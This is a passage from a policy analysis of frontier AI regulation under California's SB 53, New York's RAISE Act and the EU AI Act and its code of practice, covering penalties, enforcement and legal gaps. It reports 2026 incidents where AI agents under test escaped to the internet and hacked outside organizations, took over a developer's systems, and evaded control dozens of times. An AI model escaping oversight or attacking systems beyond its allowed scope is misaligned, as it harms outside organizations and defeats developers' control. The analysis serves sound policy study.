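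The designation probably weakens the government's threat to impose safety standards, even though it makes companies fear the government more. Tit-for-tat works only if a company can expect better treatment when it behaves responsibly. The June export controls are better evidence that Washington will act on a safety problem, because they reportedly followed a warning about weak safeguards. But they also targeted Anthropic, so other developers can't easily tell whether the government was punishing it for a flaw in its models or for its dispute with the Pentagon.

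## California and New York laws that enforce developers' own safety frameworks

California has specified in a statute when it can punish frontier AI developers, who can't easily predict what will make the federal government punish them. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Most of them already had a framework but could depart from it at little legal risk. Since 1 January 2026, they can be fined for doing so. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do much the same from 1 January 2027.

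### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each of these large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages models that it uses internally;
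- comply with the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outsiders played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
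- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

The threshold for a "catastrophic" risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

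Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

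Employees are often the only people who know that a company skipped a test. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain superiors. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for this narrow coverage.

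The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained that its broad duties were not specific enough. She had already agreed on changes with legislators, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act closely follows SB 53. It requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for any after that, but the amendments cut both maximums by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

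| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Public bodies | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Attorney General sues | The Department of Financial Services can write rules and enforce the act, and the Attorney General can seek penalties |

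*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports the shorter deadline. New York also added a duty to disclose ownership, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists among the main differences.

The more important difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to demand more detail from developers that publish vague frameworks, without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports but can't reject a framework for being too weak. New York therefore comes closer to having a real backstop, although it's unclear how boldly a financial regulator will use its new powers over AI companies.

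### A skipped test

Suppose a large developer's framework promises a two-week biological weapons test for any model that scores above 60 percent on a shorter screening test. Its new model scores 68 percent. A rival is about to release something similar, so the developer skips the longer test and puts the model on sale. A member of its safety team tells California's Attorney General, who investigates. To win a penalty, the state must prove that:

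1. the developer and the model are large enough for SB 53 to apply;
2. the framework in force on the day of release promised the longer test for a model like this one;
3. the model scored above 60 percent;
4. the developer released it without running the test.

The state doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone got hurt, and the text of SB 53 doesn't require it to show that the developer meant to violate its framework. As in most civil cases, the state only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. If the developer also announced that it had followed its framework, that statement could be a second violation.

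Company records should settle most of these points, but what the framework promised is harder to establish, as the first public allegation under SB 53 showed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that its framework required at that risk level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

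OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release, which seems fair, since OpenAI wrote them. Courts often read ambiguous contracts against the party that drafted them, and a court might read an ambiguous promise in a company's framework the same way, but SB 53 does not require it to. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

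A developer that wants to drop a test has a safer option, which is to change the framework first.

| When the developer drops the test from its framework | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Before release, and it publishes the change and its reason at once | No breach, unless the stated reason is materially false or misleading |
| Before release, but it publishes the change up to 30 days later | Unclear. The developer would say it followed its current framework, and the state would say the published one still applied |
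| Before release, and it never publishes the change | A violation for failing to publish, and perhaps another for breaking the published framework |
| After release | A breach, because the old framework applied on the day of release |

The law can therefore do almost nothing to a developer that announces the change in advance. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework or for the justification for changing it, so "our competitors no longer run this test" would probably be an adequate reason. The law does make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, as several companies have done. Legislators could go further by requiring companies to publish any weakening 60 days before it takes effect, so that a company could not drop a test because of a release planned for the following week.

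### The first year of enforcement

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This was presumably because nobody was physically hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

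In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This definition of a serious incident would cover the July attack but not agents taking over the developer's own systems, which California says has also happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's separate request for stronger internal cybersecurity would only partly fill the gap, because it would not require developers to report when their safeguards fail.

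By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

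OpenAI told Boone that every major AI lab had identified the same problem (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company said it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The only penalty in SB 53 is a fine, whereas under the older laws Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The unfair competition law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation.

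Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, tried the same route in November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and asked for court orders, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53. Private plaintiffs who sue under the unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for an advocacy group.

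By early December 2026, neither the February allegation nor the July attack had led to an announced penalty under SB 53. One year is too short to call the law a failure, but the state's most serious case so far relies on laws that predate SB 53.

### A small fine

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and 0.002 percent for one that takes in $50 billion a year. Australia's new ceiling of 5 percent of global revenue would allow a $2.5 billion fine against the larger company.

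If the new model in the example would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, waiting two weeks for the test would cost the developer about $77 million in sales. Skipping the test and lying about it might cost $2 million in fines, even if the state was certain to find out. SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations, so the total could be higher if a court counted each day or each customer separately.

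The fine alone won't persuade a developer to run an expensive test. A public lawsuit could do more, because it can force a company to hand over internal emails, worry its customers and give injured people evidence for their own claims. California therefore has a credible sanction for small breaches, such as a late report, and a severe one for large breaches, the nuisance suit, but little in between. A nuisance suit may also take years.

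### Do the laws reward vague promises?

Both laws are a form of meta-regulation, and their main strength is using what developers know. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls California's approach an answer to the dilemma that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait for evidence. SB 53 makes companies produce some of that evidence while letting them decide how to manage the risks.

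Under SB 53, a company that commits to a specific test at a specific score takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises, because vague promises are almost impossible to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than that companies choose a plan and be honest about it. The Attorney General can penalize a developer for failing to publish a "compliant" framework, and might argue that one with no real thresholds doesn't comply. But SB 53 only requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, so that case would be hard to win.

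*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) still makes a good case for starting with loose requirements. It compares broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities under a set procedure. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood, safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that governments begin with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

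California has followed only part of this advice. SB 53 contains no binding principle that models must be safe, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework. No agency closely supervises how developers apply their frameworks. The state may also lack the evidence to write better rules later. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on critical safety incidents, but the threshold excluded the Hugging Face attack, so the office may have little to report. The Department of Technology must also make annual recommendations, but only on which models and developers the law should cover. New York's Department of Financial Services is better placed to move from principles to rules, if it hires people who understand the models.

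Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, would take most of this work away from both the state and the developers. His 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes the following arrangement:

1. A government body licenses private organizations to write safety standards and audit developers.
2. A developer may choose to join one of them and earn its certificate.
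3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.
4. A developer that breaks the standards can lose its certificate, and an organization that ignores violations can lose its license.

This would deal with two weaknesses of SB 53. Someone other than the developer would write the standards, and protection from lawsuits could be worth far more to a company than avoiding a $1 million fine. Private organizations could also pay for experts whom a state agency can't afford. But developers would choose their own auditors, as they do under the White House accord, and might prefer the most lenient. Licensing is meant to keep lenient auditors out, so the government would still need enough expertise to tell them from efficient ones. Victims of misuse would lose a way to get compensation, and courts would have fewer chances to decide what counts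 as reasonable care.

Ball's incentive would have done little to prevent the July attack, because it shields developers from liability for misuse by customers, and the agents in that attack escaped during OpenAI's own tests. A developer would remain liable for such accidents with or without a certificate, so the shield adds no reason to prevent them, although a good auditor might still insist on safer tests. His proposal is more promising as an addition to a law like SB 53 than as a replacement.

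### Federal override

A federal override is a federal law or action that displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order can lead to lawsuits, but only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can displace a state law. None of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would override stronger state rules.

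SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers meet an equally strict federal reporting standard instead of California's. These provisions leave fewer grounds for a federal lawsuit. The similarity between the two states' laws does too, because it weakens the complaint that developers face a patchwork of conflicting rules.

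Companies can also challenge these laws in court. According to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, the developer xAI has sued on constitutional grounds to block a California law on disclosing training data and Colorado's broader AI law. SB 53 also forces companies to publish information, so it could face similar arguments about compelled speech. Its requirement that companies run the tests they promised would be harder to challenge on that ground, because running a test isn't speech.

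Doubts about a law's survival weaken the threat of stricter rules. The developer in the earlier example would spend up to $100 million a year to avoid a 25 percent chance of a $400 million standard. If it sees a 40 percent chance that the federal government would override the standard before it took effect, the chance of having to comply falls to 15 percent, and the most it would spend falls to $60 million a year. Passing the same rule in a second state helps if a court might strike down one state's version, but an act of Congress could displace both.

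Doubt about whether the law will last affects expensive, long-term measures most. A framework costs little to publish, so a developer will probably comply even if the law may not last. It has more reason to put off building a secure test facility that takes two years to finish. But California's law is already in force, an advantage over the laws Britain and Canada promised, and many leading developers are based in the state and can't easily leave. OpenAI also asked California to expand SB 53, which it would have had little reason to do if it had expected the law to disappear soon.

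## The EU code of practice and the AI Act behind it

California can punish developers for ignoring their own safety frameworks, but not for writing weak ones. The European Union started with legal duties in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they have done so, but the duties bind every developer that puts such a model on the EU market, including those that refused to sign the code. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

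### Two sets of duties

Article 53 of the Act covers general-purpose models of every size. Their developers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Article 55 covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must also:

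- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 is stricter than SB 53 in principle, because a developer has to reduce a risk even if its own framework doesn't commit it to doing so. But a duty to "assess and mitigate" is vague, and a code can supply the missing detail. The second paragraph of Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard with special legal status. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

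### The power to write common rules

The Act also contains a backstop in the narrower sense. Under Article 56, the Commission may set "common rules" for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if a code cannot be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A committee of member states would vote on the rules, but the European Parliament would not need to pass a new law.

It's easy to confuse this power with the power to enforce the duties themselves.

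| Situation | What a frontier AI developer must do |
|---|---|
| An adequate code exists and the developer signs it | Meet Articles 53 and 55, and show this by following the code |
| An adequate code exists and the developer does not sign it | Meet Articles 53 and 55, and show this in some other way |
| No adequate code exists | Meet Articles 53 and 55, and follow the common rules if the Commission writes any |

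The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed in 2025 that the code was adequate, so the Commission currently has no grounds for writing common rules. It could probably still do so if the code became inadequate, because the deadline in Article 56 seems to apply only to an unfinished code and the Commission has to keep monitoring the finished one. A developer opposed to such rules might argue, however, that the whole power lapsed in August 2025.

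The Act originally also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, removed this power. General validity was probably the simplest way to extend the code to companies that had not signed it, though what it would have meant for them was never clear.

In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company accepts voluntary measures to avoid a possible law. The AI Act is already law, so signing the code doesn't free a developer from its duties and only gives it a cheaper and safer way to prove that it has met them. Suppose proving compliance would cost a developer $10 million a year through the code and $30 million a year by other means. It will sign only if the code's requirements beyond those of the Act cost it less than $20 million a year. The Commission therefore can't use the code to obtain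 much more than the Act already requires, and a developer avoids little by not signing.

### How the code changed

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts could finish their text without any company's consent, whereas in Australia trade associations wrote the drafts, so one stubborn member could hold up a whole section of the industry. But the European experts knew that companies could refuse to sign, and a demanding code with few signatures would have achieved little.

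The experts published a first draft, largely an outline with open questions, in November 2024. A second followed in December and a third in March 2025. The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May and published the final code on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The most disputed change concerned which risks every developer must examine. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination. The third made it optional, which civil society groups criticized, and left four compulsory risks:

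- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The final code kept these four but also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This is a reasonable compromise, although developers can much more easily overlook a risk they have to identify themselves.

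The number of safety commitments also fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code, mostly because the experts merged them. Outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, for example, no longer have their own commitments but are still covered under others. The lower count therefore makes the final code look much weaker than it is.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the third is specific to models with systemic risk. A developer that follows it proceeds roughly like this:

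1. It writes a safety framework that divides each risk into measurable levels, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards for each level.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If they are not, it adds safeguards, or restricts or withholds the model.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release.
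5. It monitors the model after release and gives outside researchers access to study it.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. California's law does not count theft of model weights as a critical incident unless someone is hurt.

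The requirement for measurable levels would make it harder for a developer to replace a figure in its danger threshold with a word like "substantially", as Google DeepMind did. But each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. The code requires outside evaluation before release, but a developer can skip it if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

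The AI Office receives the framework and the report but does not have to approve either before the model goes on sale, so the code lacks the ratification step that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. The office at least receives these documents without asking, whereas Australia's Commissioner must request them under the new duty of care.

### Who signed

According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI.

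| Developer | Position |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Signed the whole code |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules an overreach |
| Meta | Refused to sign |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | Not on the list |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But the code describes itself as guidance that does not create or extend obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Kaplan's criticism has some basis in the details, since the code calls for outside evaluators and measurable risk levels, which Article 55 does not mention. Still, a developer that leaves these out has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are just as good,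 so refusing to sign gives it more freedom over its methods than over the results it must achieve.

Meta's refusal matters more now than in 2025. In October 2026 the company said that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but this exemption doesn't cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). If Muse Wonder counts as a model with systemic risk, Meta can't avoid Article 55 by making it open source.

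Non-signatories face a heavier burden of proof. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that they can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. xAI gets these benefits only for safety and security.

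These advantages are still hard to see from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies the press identified as having received information requests, had both signed the whole code. The Commission had good reason to question them after their agents hacked other organizations, and it would be wrong to spare a company because it had signed. But the code will attract more signatures if companies can see that Meta spends more time answering questions than Google does.

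### The Commission's pyramid

The Commission's powers over developers fit the enforcement pyramid fairly well. From mildest to most severe, they are:

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it uses a stronger power | The developer does not have to offer anything |
| Information request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It depends on what the developer knows and discloses |
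| Evaluation | Test the model itself or appoint experts, with access to source code if needed | It needs skilled staff and somewhere safe to test |
| Measures | Request changes that reduce a serious risk, or make a developer's own offer binding | For systemic risks, an evaluation usually has to come first |
| Fine | Impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer can go to court |
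| Market restriction | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It affects every customer in the EU |

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026. The duties become enforceable a year later for models on the market before August 2025. This delay makes little difference for frontier models because developers replace them so often.

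The fine is the best part of the pyramid because the Commission can vary its size. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation under SB 53. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $77 million in sales by waiting two weeks for a biological weapons test. If it expected the maximum fine for skipping the test, it would wait if it thought the chance of being fined was at least 5 percent. If it expected a fine of $150 million, the chance would have to be about 51 percent. The Commission can therefore deter breaches without catching all of them, provided it shows that it will impose substantial fines.

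Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU), but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a developer reported incidents late but its model passed the evaluation, the Commission could fine it for breaking Article 55 but would have no explicit power to order it to fix its reporting system. This may be a drafting mistake, and the Commission might be able to get the same result through a negotiated commitment.

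The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) filled the other gaps for AI systems, the finished products that developers build on their own models. For these, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also deter stalling with daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The Act's provisions on models have no clear equivalent to either power. The AI Office could use the new powers in some investigations of ChatGPT as a product, but they would be less useful for an unreleased model on a server in California.

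Finally, the Commission has no express power to stop a training run or an internal test. It can take a model off the market, but that does not affect a model that is not yet on sale.

Outsiders can help start an investigation. The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, and the panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. But an organization that a model has hacked can't use this channel unless it also builds on the model.

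### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The first known use of these powers followed the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

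At a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said the AI Office was asking about security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. It was also asking about outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

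On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

So far the Commission has followed the pyramid closely. It accepted voluntary documents first, demanded more when they proved inadequate, and may now escalate again. It also moved fairly quickly, making the requests within about ten weeks of gaining its powers. California's Attorney General was faster and had sued OpenAI by mid-November, before the Commission had opened a formal case.

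OpenAI could also argue that a fine for conduct in July 2026 would be retroactive. Its duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that failures in security or incident reporting continued after that date.

### Does the Act cover tests?

Some lawyers argue that the incidents are outside the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* identifies the two relevant provisions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 3(63) leaves models used only for these purposes out of the definition of a general-purpose model. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so on this reading the AI Office has no authority over the incidents.

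The exemption has a sensible purpose. A university training an experimental model should not have to satisfy the AI Office before it knows whether the model works. Developers also need to provoke dangerous behavior to study it, and might do so less often if every bad result could lead to a fine.

There are also arguments that the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That fits Article 55, which expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. Article 55 also requires developers to attack their own models in tests, and it would be odd for the Act to require those tests without regulating their safety. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test met that description once the agents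 reached the internet. This argument is weaker, because the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned the escapes.

Much may depend on which model escaped and what else the company was using it for. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) indicates that a developer can put a model "on the market" by using it in its own systems. The exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

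| Model that escapes during a test | How strong is the exemption argument? |
|---|---|
| An experimental model that nobody uses outside research | Strong |
| An unreleased model that already helps to run the developer's products | Weak, because this use may count as putting it on the market |
| A new version of a model that is already on sale | Unclear. The developer would call it a separate prototype, and the Commission could treat it as part of the existing model |
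| A model that is already on sale | Very weak, because the exemption covers only the period before release |

The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. Article 55 deals with systemic risks "at Union level", so a case will be easier to defend if someone in Europe was harmed.

The code's safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development, so the Commission can fairly say that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage the risks of testing when they signed it. But the code creates no binding duties, and the Commission can impose a fine only for a breach of the Act. If a court accepted the exemption argument, the Commission couldn't fine either company for breaking that promise.

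The Act's drafters assumed that a model becomes dangerous mainly when customers get it, which is a poor assumption for models that can hack other organizations during a test. British and Californian law have similar gaps. The simplest remedy would be to keep the exemption for ordinary research but remove it for models that pass the systemic risk threshold during training. That would require another amendment, and until then developers have good reason to keep arguing that the exemption covers these models.

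### Staff and experience

Forty of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They could probably supervise a handful of developers if they did nothing else, but they also have to read reports on every major release, judge the methods of companies that did not sign the code, and prepare cases against some of the richest companies in the world. Britain's AISI has more than twice as many specialists but no legal powers.

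Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus states that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but makes this subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any money. It also adds to the office's work, which now includes supervising AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

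The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests it will open cases but may be slow to finish them. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, months after the law's main duties took effect for large platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, an AI investigation opened now would end in late 2028.

Delay weakens a fine less than it weakens a promised standard. At the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, a $1.5 billion fine two years away is equivalent to about $1.24 billion today, and it can't become obsolete, because it punishes something the company has already done. But other developers have to wait just as long to learn what the Commission considers a breach, though they could find out sooner through binding commitments. Christoph thinks such commitments could become a powerful tool if the Commission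 uses them early and openly, but warns that accepting vague assurances would show companies that it is reluctant to confront them.

### Pressure from Washington

Nearly all the developers the Commission might fine are American. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminate against American companies. After the Commission fined X that December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European firms and named several, including Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer.

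The Commission fined X despite the earlier threat, which suggests that trade pressure doesn't always work. But the fine was modest under a law that allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and nobody outside the Commission knows whether it would have been higher without the threat. In June 2026, Virkkunen still wanted to move faster on AI without weakening the EU's rules, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

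Washington could also ask developers to withhold new models from the AI Office, as it did with Britain's AISI in September 2026. But a developer that refused the AI Office access would risk a fine, so it would have a reason to resist Washington's request. The EU is a much larger market than Britain, so a developer's threat to leave is less believable.

### The postponement

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

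Virkkunen said in September 2025 that she opposed delaying the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, but the Commission proposed the postponement two months later. This put companies that had already paid to prepare for August 2026 at a disadvantage to those that had counted on a delay, and more companies may count on one next time.

The official reason for the postponement was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That reason doesn't apply to frontier AI developers, because the code was finished and the AI Office already existed. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models, but the EU did not grant it. The postponement is therefore stronger evidence that the EU will postpone deadlines when its own preparations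 are late than that it will yield to frontier AI developers.

The deadlines for new frontier models have now passed, so the Commission can no longer help their developers by proposing to delay the rules again. It could still be lenient by declining to open a case or accepting a weak commitment, either of which would attract much less attention than amending the Act.

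## Australia's plan for mandatory frontier AI standards

In November 2026, the Australian government announced six duties for frontier AI developers and a new regulator to enforce them. It has not yet introduced a bill, and it has dropped a similar plan before. Developers would also find it easier to leave Australia, which has about 28 million people, than the EU, which has about 450 million.

### Three policies in two years

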